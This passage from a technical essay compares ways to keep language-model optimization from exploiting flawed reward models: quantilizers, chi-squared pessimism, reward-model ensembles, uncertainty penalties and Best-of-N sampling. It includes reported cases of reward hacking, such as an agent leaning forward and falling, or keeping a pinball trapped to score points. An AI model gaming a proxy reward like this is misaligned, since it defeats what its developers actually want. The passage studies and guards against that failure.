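| Hopper | More than 3,700 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time before falling, plus distance | Leaned forward and fell over |
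| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Kept the ball bouncing between two bumpers |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction, q. He compared quantilizers with q from 0.5 down to 0.01, using five training runs for each value, with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

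The maximizer earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward in all three games, and the quantilizers beat it on true reward. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than the plain imitator, but larger values of q gave little improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator.

The Hopper result shows when quantilizing works. Among the human players, leaning forward correlated with hopping well, so the demonstrations with the most lean were also good ones. The proxy was misleading only outside the range of human play, where the maximizer ended up.

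Video Pinball was the only game that met the theorem's condition, because its hidden penalty can never be a gain. But the test was weak, since lowering q should have raised the proxy reward and Carey found no clear trend. This suggests that the networks did not reproduce the better games in their training data. Only about four of the 380 demonstrations are in the top 1%. Carey notes that a trained quantilizer only approximates the theorem's distribution, and that it learns from a sample of the base distribution rather than the distribution itself. The experiments are therefore good evidence against maximizing these proxies, but only modest evidence that quantilizing improves on imitation.

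### Selection in bits

Choosing from the top fraction q amounts to log2(1/q) bits of selection, which is 3.3 bits at q = 0.1, 6.6 bits at q = 0.01 and 20 bits at one in a million. One objection to quantilizers is that they are nearly equivalent to a perfect maximizer limited to that many bits of output. Restricting output has generally not satisfied people who worry about powerful maximizers, so by this argument quantilizers shouldn't satisfy them either.

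The argument for the equivalence first compares a quantilizer with the best strategy that n bits can describe. If the base distribution favours short descriptions, that strategy has a base probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ, up to a constant factor. A quantilizer with q set to that probability keeps only strategies that score at least as well. Conversely, a pseudo-random generator can produce a long list of samples from the base distribution. At least one of the first few times 2ⁿ samples almost certainly falls in the top 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution, and a maximizer can specify that sample with n bits plus a constant, so it does about as well as a quantilizer.

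The first half depends on the base distribution. A distribution that favours short programs may include powerful strategies that no person would think of, and a few bits are enough to pick one out. If the distribution instead imitates people, a maximizer restricted to two bits could only choose the imitator's random seed, picking the best of four human-like attempts. This is Best-of-4, which makes no attempt more than four times likelier. The equivalence also concerns performance on the stated goal, and it doesn't establish that the two agents cause the same hidden harms.

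The objection is stronger as a complaint about usefulness. Each extra bit of selection doubles the number of draws, so 10 bits take about a thousand and 20 bits take about a million. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing a model trained on human text adds little optimization for the many draws it takes, and is likely to be uncompetitive with a bigger model trained for longer. The post's author allowed that "targeted impact", Taylor's extension that requires low impact only within a restricted domain, might change this. A reply in the discussion says that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than other kinds of system when the training distribution really is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering, and were never supposed to make models trained on human text safer. Those conditions exclude the most ambitious tasks. As a commenter on *Why don't quantilizers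 also cut off the upper end* observes, a developer who wants an AI to cure cancer wants it to do something unlikely, so can't also restrict it to likely actions.

### Choosing q

Taylor's theorem holds for every q and doesn't recommend one. A q that is too large lets in mediocre outputs, and one that is too small may leave only outputs that the reward model overrates. If the developer knows k, though, the worst-case formula determines the best choice, which is the q that maximizes

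E[r(y)] − k/q.

To find the best q, one starts with the highest-scoring outputs and lowers the cut-off for as long as the next output scores above the current guaranteed value. In the three-output example with k = 0.016, keeping only C guarantees −10. B scores 2, which is above −10, so including it helps, and including all of B raises the guarantee to 1.88. A scores 0, which is below 1.88, so the quantilizer should stop at q = 0.1.

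The same q is best in this example for any k between 0.004 and 0.204. Below that range, the maximizer has the best guarantee. Above it, every guarantee is negative, and the developer should use none of the outputs if doing nothing is worth zero. The range is wide because the scores are far apart. If the base model's scores instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best q is about 18% for k = 0.1, 2.6% for k = 0.01 and 0.3% for k = 0.001. A developer who misjudges k by a factor of ten will then choose a q that is off by nearly as much.

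This is a serious weakness, because k is the average of a cost that is hidden by definition. A developer could estimate k by having people carefully review base-model outputs, but a sample of a few hundred would probably contain no output as rare as C, which accounts for all of k here. The formula does at least reduce the problem of choosing q to that of bounding k, which concerns only the base model. It also lets a developer under pressure to lower q calculate how much the change could raise the expected cost.

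### A costly base and errors at the top

The bound is a multiple of the base model's expected cost, so it offers little protection when that cost is already high. If one base-model output in 1,000 is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may produce a catastrophe up to 10% of the time. If one in 100 is, the bound allows a catastrophe every time. The earlier variation in which B and C each had a base probability of 0.05 has the same problem. There k is 0.8, so the bound at q = 0.1 is 8, and the quantilizer did worse than the base model because it reached that bound. The theorem holds in this case but doesn't prevent the bad result. When only outputs with high hidden costs get high scores, every quantilizer with a small q will do badly, and the developer needs a better reward model.

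The quantilizer also keeps the highest-scoring outputs, the ones a maximizer would choose. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* asks why a quantilizer doesn't sample between, say, the 90th and 99th percentiles. One answer is that Taylor's assumption allows any output to carry the hidden cost. Dropping the top 1% gives up the best scores and makes the remaining outputs about 11 times likelier instead of 10, which raises the worst-case cost.

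Developers often know more than that assumption allows. If they expect the reward model's errors to grow towards the top of the ranking, as the winner's curse suggests, cutting off the top can improve the guarantee. In the three-output example, removing C raises the expected true reward from 1.88 to 2. A commenter on the post adds that a developer who knew the distributions of the true reward and of a heavy-tailed error could calculate the best percentile and always take the action at that point, instead of choosing randomly. But the commenter warns that small mistakes about those distributions, particularly the error's, can change the answer a lot.

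## The case for pessimism about uncertain rewards

A developer who cuts off the top of the ranking has to know where the reward model's errors are. Pessimism lowers uncertain scores instead, which requires only an idea of how wrong each score could be. On this view, the tilted distribution is the wrong target because it uses only r(y), a single best estimate, so a score of 6 gets the same weight whether the reward model's training data contained thousands of similar texts or none.

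Some researchers subtract an estimate of uncertainty from each reward score before optimizing it. Huang and colleagues leave the scores unchanged and replace the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty.

### How far off a score can be

Let r* be the true reward. The mean squared error that Huang and colleagues use is

ε² = Σ p0(y) (r(y) − r*(y))².

A reward model can have a small ε² and still have large errors on rare outputs. Each output y contributes p0(y) times its squared error to ε², so the error on y can be as large as ε/√p0(y). In the three-output example, ε² is 0.256, so the error could be as large as 0.5 points on A, 1.6 points on B or 16 points on C. The actual error on C is 16 points because C accounts for all of ε².

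For a whole distribution p, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error:

Σ p(y) |r(y) − r*(y)| ≤ √(cov(p) ε²), where cov(p) = Σ p(y) · p(y)/p0(y).

The coverage coefficient, cov(p), is the average probability ratio over outputs sampled from p. It is 1 for the base model, about 10 for a policy that always returns B, and 1,000 for a policy that always returns C. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If 1% of samples from p are a million times more likely under p than under the base model, they add about 0.14 to the KL divergence and 10,000 to the coverage coefficient.

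Coverage also limits what any method can achieve. Let p* be some good distribution that the developer would like to match, and let regret be the shortfall in expected true reward against it. Huang and colleagues prove that every method has a regret of at least

¼ √(cov(p*) ε²)

in some case with that error and that coverage (for coefficients of 16 or more). With a coefficient of 100 and ε² = 0.01, this is 0.25. More computation can't lower the limit, because the method sees only the imperfect scores.

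### Why more draws eventually hurt Best-of-N

Best-of-N makes no output more than N times likelier, so its coverage coefficient is at most N and its average error is at most √(N ε²). If scores lie between 0 and Rmax, its regret is at most a constant times

Rmax · cov(p*) · log(Rmax/ε) / N + √(N ε²),

provided N is large enough. The first term reflects the risk that the N draws contain nothing as good as p* would produce, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term reflects the overrated outputs that selection picks up, and it keeps growing. In the three-output example, Best-of-10 overrates its own outputs by 0.16 on average, well below the limit of 1.6. Best-of-1000 overrates them by about 10, against a limit of 16. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases regret really does grow like √(N ε²), up to logarithmic factors.

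Choosing N to balance the two terms gives Best-of-N a regret proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the lower limit for all methods is proportional to ε. If a better reward model reduced ε by a factor of 1,000, the limit would fall by the same factor, but the regret of Best-of-N would fall by a factor of only 100. In general, no choice of N avoids this gap, because N must be small to protect against reward errors and large to find good outputs.

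Best-of-N has a better guarantee when the largest probability ratio of p* is small as well as the average one, a condition Huang and colleagues call uniform coverage. Setting N to the largest ratio times a logarithmic factor then gives a regret proportional to ε again. The largest ratio can be much higher than the average. Suppose p* usually returns outputs that it makes twice as likely as the base model does, but 0.1% of the time returns one that it makes 1,000 times as likely. The average ratio is then about 3, while the largest is 1,000.

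They coincide when answers are graded only as right or wrong. Restricting the base model to its correct answers multiplies the probability of each one by the same factor, one over the base model's chance of being right. The experiments below all use right-or-wrong tasks in their main comparisons.

### A tilt that grows linearly

Since the average error depends on the coverage coefficient, Huang and colleagues penalize that coefficient directly. They maximize

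E[r(y)] − (1/λ) χ²(p‖p0), where χ²(p‖p0) = ½ Σ p0(y) (p(y)/p0(y) − 1)².

(They write β for 1/λ.) The chi-squared divergence, in this version, equals half of cov(p) − 1. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that each probability ratio is now a linear function of reward instead of an exponential one:

p(y) = p0(y) · max(0, λ(r(y) − t)).

The constant t makes the probabilities add up to one, and any output that scores below t gets a probability of zero. When the tilt is weak, the result is close to that of the exponential tilt, because exp(x) is close to 1 + x when x is small. The two differ more at high scores, because each extra point of reward multiplies the exponential weight but only adds to the linear one.

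A short derivation shows why this counts as pessimism. The true reward of any p is at least its proxy reward minus √(cov(p) ε²), and the square root of a product ab is never more than a/(2λ) + λb/2. Therefore

E[r*(y)] ≥ E[r(y)] − cov(p)/(2λ) − λε²/2.

The right-hand side is the chi-squared objective, apart from terms that don't depend on p, so maximizing that objective maximizes a guaranteed lower bound on the true reward. Applying the same inequality to p* and setting λ = √cov(p*)/ε gives a regret of at most 2√(cov(p*) ε²). This is eight times the lower limit, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

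In the three-output example, the two tilts compare as follows.

| λ | P(C), exponential | True reward, exponential | P(C), linear | True reward, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.28 | 0.004 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.198 | −1.26 | 0.007 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.963 | −9.56 | 0.013 | 0.78 |
| 6.3 | 1.000 | −10.00 | 0.035 | 1.58 |
| 50 | 1.000 | −10.00 | 0.208 | −0.50 |

If the goal is to always return B, the formula for λ gives 6.3. The linear tilt then earns 1.58, compared with 1.88 for the quantilizer with q = 0.1, and the inequality guarantees at least 0.49.

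The last row shows that a linear tilt can also be too strong. Choosing λ well requires knowing ε, which is as hard to measure as Taylor's average hidden cost because both can depend on outputs too rare to appear in a small sample.

### Drawing from the linear tilt

Huang and colleagues call their algorithm InferenceTimePessimism. It changes no weights in the language model and needs only samples and scores.

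1. Draw N outputs from the base model and score them.
2. Find the value of t at which the weights max(0, λ(r(y) − t)) average exactly 1 over the draws. Sorting the scores makes this quick, because the average falls steadily as t rises.
3. Go through a set of N draws one at a time. Accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by M, where M = λ(Rmax − t) is the largest weight possible. Return the first output accepted.
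4. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the base model.

The third step is rejection sampling, a standard way to turn draws from one distribution into draws from another. In the example at λ = 1, t is about −0.8, and M is 6.8 if the highest possible score is 6. The algorithm accepts 12% of draws of A, 41% of draws of B and every draw of C, and it needs about seven draws on average to accept one.

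Here λ sets the degree of caution, and N only has to be large enough for the procedure to work, roughly λ Rmax draws. Increasing N further brings the result closer to the linear tilt, so the guarantee holds however large N becomes. True reward can still fall somewhat as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level. Huang and colleagues also prove that any method with the best possible regret needs at least about 1/ε draws, so their algorithm uses close to the minimum number.

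### Where the exponential falls short

Huang and colleagues have two objections to using the ordinary exponential tilt instead. One comes from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), which applied the chi-squared penalty during training. According to that paper, the tilt can fail to achieve the best possible regret, whatever the value of λ.

A small change to the example shows how. Suppose B has a base probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1, which the reward model gets right. C has a base probability of one in a million, a true reward of 0 and a score of 10. A has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. The error ε² is then only 0.0001. The exponential tilt needs a fairly large λ to make B more likely than A, since B's score is only one point higher. But C's score is ten points higher than A's, so the tilt multiplies C's probability by the tenth power of the factor it applies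 to B's. The expected true reward peaks at 0.24 when λ = 1.15, where the model returns B 24% of the time. The linear tilt with the λ from the formula above returns B 99.7% of the time.

Best-of-100 does even better here, at 99.99%, because returning B requires a largest ratio of only 10. The example is therefore evidence against the exponential but not against Best-of-N.

The other objection is that rejection sampling from the exponential tilt takes too many draws, at least about exp(λ Rmax), compared with about λ Rmax for the linear tilt. With scores up to 20 and λ = 1, that is 485 million draws against a few dozen. This is an objection to rejection sampling more than to the exponential tilt itself. A developer can train a network towards the exponential tilt without drawing that many samples, and Soft Best-of-N needs fewer draws because it only approximates the tilt.

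### A tuned penalty against an untuned N

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (harder problems) and the college mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU. For each question, they generated about 20,000 answers from a base model and repeatedly drew subsets from that pool. They scored the answers with four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model on GSM8K with N = 8,192.

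| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Phi-3-Mini, Best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimism | Mistral-7B, Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (weakest) | +0.87 | −5.61 | +4.15 | −12.10 |
| Gemma-RM | +5.61 | +4.10 | +25.41 | +22.46 |
| Llama-RM | +12.03 | +12.12 | +57.30 | +58.31 |
| ArmoRM (strongest) | +12.44 | +13.12 | +53.19 | +63.69 |

With the weakest reward model, pessimism turned a clear loss for Phi-3-Mini into roughly no change (standard error 0.94). With the strongest reward model, Best-of-N was slightly ahead for Phi-3-Mini and well ahead for Mistral-7B. Many of the differences on the other two benchmarks were not statistically significant.

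The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose the best penalty weight for their own algorithm but held N at 8,192 for Best-of-N. They report that Best-of-N performs about as well when N is tuned too. They attribute this to the answers being simply right or wrong, a case where Best-of-N already has a good guarantee. They expect a larger gap where quality is a matter of degree, as with the correctness of a whole proof, but they didn't test this. A small trial on open-ended instructions was too noisy to tell the methods apart.

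On one GSM8K problem, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer, so more draws could only help. In such a case, a penalty for uncertainty has nothing to fix and reduces accuracy somewhat. The experiments support pessimism as a safeguard for a developer who doesn't know how good the reward model is or when to stop drawing, but they don't show that it beats a well-chosen N.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the score

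The chi-squared penalty treats all rare outputs alike. A developer who can tell which scores are doubtful may prefer to lower only those, by replacing r(y) with

r(y) − w u(y),

where u(y) estimates the uncertainty and w says how much it counts. The developer can then tilt by the new score or feed it to Best-of-N.

A plain Bayesian update gives an output more weight when its reward is more uncertain, as the case of C's two possible scores showed. If the developer's beliefs about a reward follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average likelihood is exp(λμ + λ²σ²/2), as if the output had scored μ + λσ²/2. A pessimist tilts by μ − wσ instead.

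The usual estimate of u(y) comes from an ensemble, a set of reward models trained in slightly different ways. Suppose K models score an output, K − 1 of them give it s, and the remaining one gives it s + h. The mean is s + h/K and the standard deviation is h√(K − 1)/K. Subtracting w standard deviations from the mean leaves

s + (h/K)(1 − w√(K − 1)).

With five models the bracket is 1 − 2w. The high-scoring model's extra h points have no effect on the combined score at w = 0.5 and lower it by h/5 at w = 1. Suppose four models give C a 0 and one gives it a 30. The mean is 6, as in the original example, so a tilt by the mean at λ = 1 still returns C about 20% of the time. The standard deviation is 12, so C's score at w = 1 becomes −6 and its probability falls below two in a million. The expected true reward rises from −1.26 to 0.90.

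Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean can also penalize good outputs. If four reward models give an output the same high score and a fifth scores it h points lower, the mean minus one standard deviation falls by 0.6h, three times as much as the mean alone. An unusually good answer that one model scores too low can therefore lose to a mediocre one that all five score the same.

### What ensembles fixed

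Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They used the setup of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In some runs, they also flipped 25% of its labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators.

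The Best-of-N experiments went up to N = 12,500. With either of the two conservative scores, the gold score never fell as N increased. The mean score led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. All three scores beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, the conservative scores reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a weak KL penalty, equivalent to λ = 100, stopped the remaining overoptimization without noticeably reducing performance. With noisy labels and a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times heavier (λ = 5), and performance suffered. This is the best evidence that conservative scores and KL penalties complement each other, since a more conservative score lets the developer use a much stronger tilt.

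The test favoured ensembles in one respect. The gold model both labelled the training data and scored the final results, so a systematic bias in the labels could never count as an error. The remaining errors came from random label noise and the limits of the smaller models, and combining models is a good way to deal with random errors.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. To combine Bradley–Terry scores, they had to add a small term to the training objective. Without that term, adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt leaves the objective unchanged, so the lowest or median score across models is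 meaningless.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. They disagreed much more about the outputs that optimization selects. On summarization and dialogue, two reward models with different pretraining picked different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Reward models that shared pretraining tended to overrate the same winners. Training a language model against one of the reward models lowered their agreement further.

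Ensembles therefore worked better when their members had different pretraining, although ensembles with shared pretraining also beat single reward models. The members of Coste and colleagues' five-model ensembles shared their pretraining. Pretraining several models takes a lot of computation, and most later work has tried to reduce it instead. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives each member only its own final layer on a shared network and takes the lowest score, which Eisenstein and colleagues found worked less well than the mean, the median or the mean minus a standard deviation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from a single reward model to avoid the memory and computation that even fine-tuned ensembles need. Reducing computation in these ways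 may also reduce the diversity that makes an ensemble useful.

### Errors that every model shares

Disagreement reveals an error only if some models don't make it. We can write the score from model m as

r*(y) + b(y) + e_m(y),

where b(y) is an error common to all the models and e_m(y) is particular to one. The standard deviation across models depends only on the e_m(y). If all five models score C at 6, the standard deviation is zero, the penalty vanishes, and a tilt at λ = 1 returns C as often as it did with one model. Adding more models of the same kind doesn't help. The penalty can even make matters worse, because it pushes probability away from disputed outputs and towards those that every model overrates.

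Eisenstein and colleagues found this in practice. In one of their examples, all the reward models gave a positive score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the user. Language models trained against the ensembles still learned recognizable tricks. Summaries became too short when the reward measured factual accuracy and too long when it measured overall quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

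Some shared errors come from the data rather than the models. If annotators prefer longer answers, every reward model that fits their choices well will score longer answers higher, whatever its pretraining. The models then predict annotators' choices accurately and with little uncertainty, but their scores don't match what the developer wants. An ensemble can't detect this error unless at least one member was trained on different evidence.

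The chi-squared penalty doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on disagreement between the models. It limits how much probability any rare output can gain, including one that all the models overrate. In the original example, where nothing marks C's score as doubtful, the linear tilt at λ = 1 returns C 0.7% of the time. However, the penalty limits a rare output just as much when the output really is excellent.

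### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, propose a measure of uncertainty that needs only one reward model. They adapt curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique in which an agent earns a bonus for reaching situations where its predictions are poor. Their method, caution, turns the bonus into a penalty.

The developer freezes the reward model and trains a second, smaller network to predict the activations of one of the reward model's early layers. The training text is the base model's answers to ordinary training questions. This step needs no human labels. The second network predicts well on text like its training data and badly on unusual text, so its squared error serves as the uncertainty estimate u(y). The developer then puts the reward r and the uncertainty u on a common scale, subtracts a multiple of u from r, and returns the highest-scoring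 of N outputs.

Yu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and an OpenAssistant reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so the other two tasks test the method on unfamiliar questions. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N up to 512, then the accuracy at N = 512, both in percent.

| Task | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
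| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K the combined score prevented most of the decline. It also beat the reward model by 3.3 points at the reward model's best N, a stronger result than Huang and colleagues obtained. Yu and colleagues argue that the chi-squared penalty is too conservative because it penalizes every unusual output equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it.

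Final accuracy was 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. The paper gives the weight as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but its main result fits 0.8. Replacing the reward model's activations with the output of a randomly initialized network reduced the best final accuracy to 74.9%. A more elaborate predictor, which matched the activations more closely, gave slightly worse results, probably because it also predicted unusual text well.

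On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model worked best. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model being unreliable on such problems. That is plausible, but it also means that the gain on these tasks doesn't come from using reward better. Selecting the most typical output is closer to strengthening the base model's tendencies than to optimizing anything.

Their case study suggests that part of the improvement may come from following the required format, which an ordinary rule could check. On one problem, the reward model gave its highest score to a long, wrong answer that lacked the required line with the final number, while caution selected a short, correct and properly formatted one. Yu and colleagues also note that on easier problems many answers contain the right number but not in the required format, and that the penalty alone filters these out.

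They also prove that caution beats Best-of-N in a simplified setting, where outputs are vectors drawn from a normal distribution and both the true reward and the reward model are linear. The reward model is exactly right about the directions that matter and errs only in directions that should have no effect, which represent unfamiliar features. However large N is, caution's true reward is expected to fall short of the best of the N draws by no more than a fixed amount, while the shortfall for Best-of-N grows without limit. The true reward from Best-of-N still rises with N in this setting, but more slowly than the best available reward. When the errors vary as much as the true reward, for instance, Best-of-N gets 71% of the best available reward at every N. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the decline seen in the experiments.

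The assumption that errors occur only on unfamiliar features also excludes the errors that ensembles miss. If the base model often writes long or flattering answers, the predictor becomes accurate on them, so u(y) is small and the penalty barely lowers their inflated scores. The penalty would lower C's score if its text were strange, but C could equally be an ordinary-looking answer with a false claim in it. A developer who suspects such errors needs new information about the true reward, such as a correctness check or fresh labels from people who don't share the bias.

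## The case for maximizing

Tilting, quantilizing and pessimism all give up some proxy reward to protect against errors in the score. A defender of maximizing would instead use everything the developer knows about those errors to estimate each output's true reward, then return the output with the highest estimate.

### Why randomizing can't raise an average

Let m(y) be the expected true reward of output y, given everything the developer knows. That includes the score, the text, the reward model's record on similar texts, and the base model's probability for y if it says anything about quality. A distribution p then has an expected true reward of

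Σ p(y) m(y).

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the largest m(y). Always returning the output with the highest m(y) is therefore at least as good as any random choice.

Suppose output D has an expected true reward of 5.0 and output E has 4.9. If the base model gives them equal probability, sampling from the tilted distribution at λ = 1 returns D 52% of the time. The expected reward is then 4.95, slightly less than from always returning D. If the base model makes E 99 times as likely as D, sampling returns D only about 1% of the time. The comparison is the same if D's reward is uncertain, say an even chance of 15 or −5, because its expected value is still 5.0. A developer who prefers a certain 4.9 to that gamble should measure reward on a scale that reflects the preference. E then has the higher expected reward, and the developer should return E every time.

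The loss is small here because there are only two outputs. If one output has a reward of 5 and a thousand others have a reward of 3, and all are equally likely before tilting, then sampling from the tilted distribution at λ = 1 returns the best output 0.7% of the time and gives an expected reward of 3.01.

The winner's curse doesn't refute this argument, because the top-scoring output may still be the best choice even though its score is probably too high. With independent, normally distributed errors, as in the calculation by Gao and colleagues, a higher score still means a higher expected true reward. A lower-scoring output is the better choice only if high scores are wrong often enough. In the three-output example, C scores 6 but its true reward might be −10, while B's true reward is 2. A maximizer of expected true reward should choose C if the chance of −10 is below 25%, and B if it is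 higher. At even odds, it chooses B, for an expected true reward of 2. The Bayesian update that averaged the two likelihoods still returned C 11% of the time, and its expected true reward under the same beliefs is only 0.58.

### What can justify a random choice

Suppose either D or E has a hidden flaw that lowers its score by 10 points. If the flaw is equally likely to be in either, the expected score is 0 for D, −0.1 for E and −0.05 for a coin flip between them, so D is still best. Now suppose an opponent sees the developer's probabilities and puts the flaw in the likelier output. Always returning D now gives an expected score of −5, while the coin flip still gives −0.05. Randomizing helps here because the opponent has to place the flaw before the draw.

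The guarantees of Taylor and of Brekelmans and colleagues both assume an opponent like this. A reward model's errors don't ordinarily change in response to the developer's probabilities, although an attacker who can try many prompts might look for one where the top-scoring output is bad. A developer who can't assign any probability to the flaw might also prepare for the worst case, and by the same arithmetic, the coin flip would be better. A Bayesian would answer that even a rough probability is enough to make one output the better choice.

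The value of variety is a reason to score the whole set of answers, much as the forum commenter proposed for drafts, rather than to draw answers at random. If thousands of users would receive the same wrong answer, the combined harm may be greater than the sum of the separate harms, and a score for the whole set can include that extra harm.

### Best-of-N as limited maximizing

Developers who maximize reward at inference time usually use Best-of-N sampling. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that it has the same objective as reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Best-of-N is still restrained, because it can only return one of N texts sampled from the base model.

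Its KL divergence from the base model grows slowly with N. Many papers give it as exactly log N − (N − 1)/N, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is only an upper bound. To see why, line up the outputs by score between 0 and 1, giving each an interval as long as its base probability. Drawing a uniform random number u and returning the output whose interval contains it is the same as sampling from the base model. Best-of-N draws N such numbers and uses the largest, which has density N u^(N−1). The KL divergence of this density from the uniform one is

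log N + (N − 1) E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N,

because the average of log u for the largest number is −1/N. Converting u to an output discards the exact position within the interval, and discarding information can't increase a KL divergence.

The bound is loose when some outputs are very likely. With two equally likely outputs, the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the bound is 5.9 at N = 1,000. If no output has a base probability above δ, the bound is off by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, so it is accurate for long, open-ended answers. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found it loose even at N of about 20. Papers that used the bound as the KL have therefore sometimes made Best-of-N look worse than it is, but never better.

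Best-of-N gains a lot for this much KL. Its win rate is the chance that its output scores higher than a fresh draw from the base model. Of N + 1 draws, each is equally likely to be the best, so without ties the win rate is N/(N + 1), or 80% at N = 4 and 94% at N = 16. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derived the distribution with the highest possible win rate at a given KL:

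p(y) ∝ p0(y) exp(c Q(y)),

where Q(y) is the share of base-model outputs that score no higher than y, and c sets the strength. Best-of-2 wins 66.7% of the time, against 67.6% for this optimum at the same KL. The gap is smaller still for larger N.

The optimum is also an exponential tilt, but of an output's rank, Q(y), instead of its raw score. Because Q(y) can't exceed 1, an extreme score has no extra influence. At the KL of Best-of-10, the optimum raises no output's probability by more than a factor of about 11. This suggests that the exponential tilt is dangerous mainly because developers apply it to raw scores.

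The theorem treats scores as continuous, with no ties, and it uses the same reward to rank outputs and to decide which output wins a comparison. An output that scores highly because of an error in the reward model therefore counts as a win. Gui and colleagues do give a practical reason to prefer Best-of-N to an explicit KL penalty. A developer has to estimate KL from samples, and training can exploit errors in that estimate. In their experiments, the length of trained models' answers varied greatly without a matching difference in estimated KL.

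Beirami and colleagues also analyze a method that draws outputs until one scores above a threshold. If a tenth of outputs pass, the result is the quantilizer with q = 0.1, which has a KL of 2.30 and a win rate of 95%. Best-of-26 has nearly the same KL and a win rate of 96.3%. However, it always takes 26 draws, while the threshold method takes ten on average.

### When Best-of-N resembles the tilt

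Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, show that Best-of-N can come close to the tilt of the raw score. They compare the two on texts of m tokens, with N = exp(mδ) and a tilt whose KL from the base model is mδ. As m grows, the KL between the two distributions, divided by m, goes to zero. They assume that tokens are independent and identically distributed, and that a text's reward is the sum of bounded token rewards. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend the result to texts where each step depends on the one before and rewards are summed over adjacent steps.

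The required N is often impractically large. At 0.1 nats per token, a text of 200 tokens needs about 485 million draws. The result also concerns the average difference per token, so the difference between whole texts may keep growing with length. However, Yang and colleagues found close agreement in small numerical tests. With more than 1,000 possible outputs and randomly chosen probabilities and rewards, the KL between the two methods stayed below 0.01 for every N up to 1,000.

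Random rewards of this kind are unlikely to include an output like C. In the three-output example, the tilt with the same KL as Best-of-10 (λ = 0.93) returns C 15% of the time, compared with 1% for Best-of-10. The tilt's proxy reward is higher, at 1.59 compared with 1.34, but its true reward is lower, at −0.77 compared with 1.18.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar give the exact condition under which best-of-N and reward-tilted sampling agree when the text is a single step and scores never tie. Best-of-N multiplies an output's base density by N Q(y)^(N−1), where Q(y) is the probability that a base sample scores no higher than y. This is a tilt by (N − 1) log Q(y), which matches a tilt by λ r(y) only if log Q(y) rises linearly with the score up to some maximum. Most outputs must then score fairly close to the maximum, with exponentially fewer at lower scores. When nearly all outputs have low scores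 and a rare one scores far above them, the two methods can differ greatly.

Best-of-N's practical advantage over tilting may also be shrinking. In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) approximate the tilt during generation. On a diffusion language model, they matched Best-of-N's results with 20–40% fewer queries to the model.

### Rewards that a program can check

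Maximizing is most attractive when the score is nearly the same as the true reward. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so if the developer wants a proof of a correctly stated theorem, any accepted proof will do. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the results, are less reliable because a wrong program can pass them.

Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 20% of attempts, and the tests pass 90% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones. Then 22% of attempts pass, and 82% of those are correct. Sampling until a program passes gives the base model's distribution conditioned on passing, which is the limit of the tilt for large λ. A moderate tilt makes little sense here, because at λ = 1, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, it returns a failing program 57% of the time, and its answers are correct only 37% of the time.

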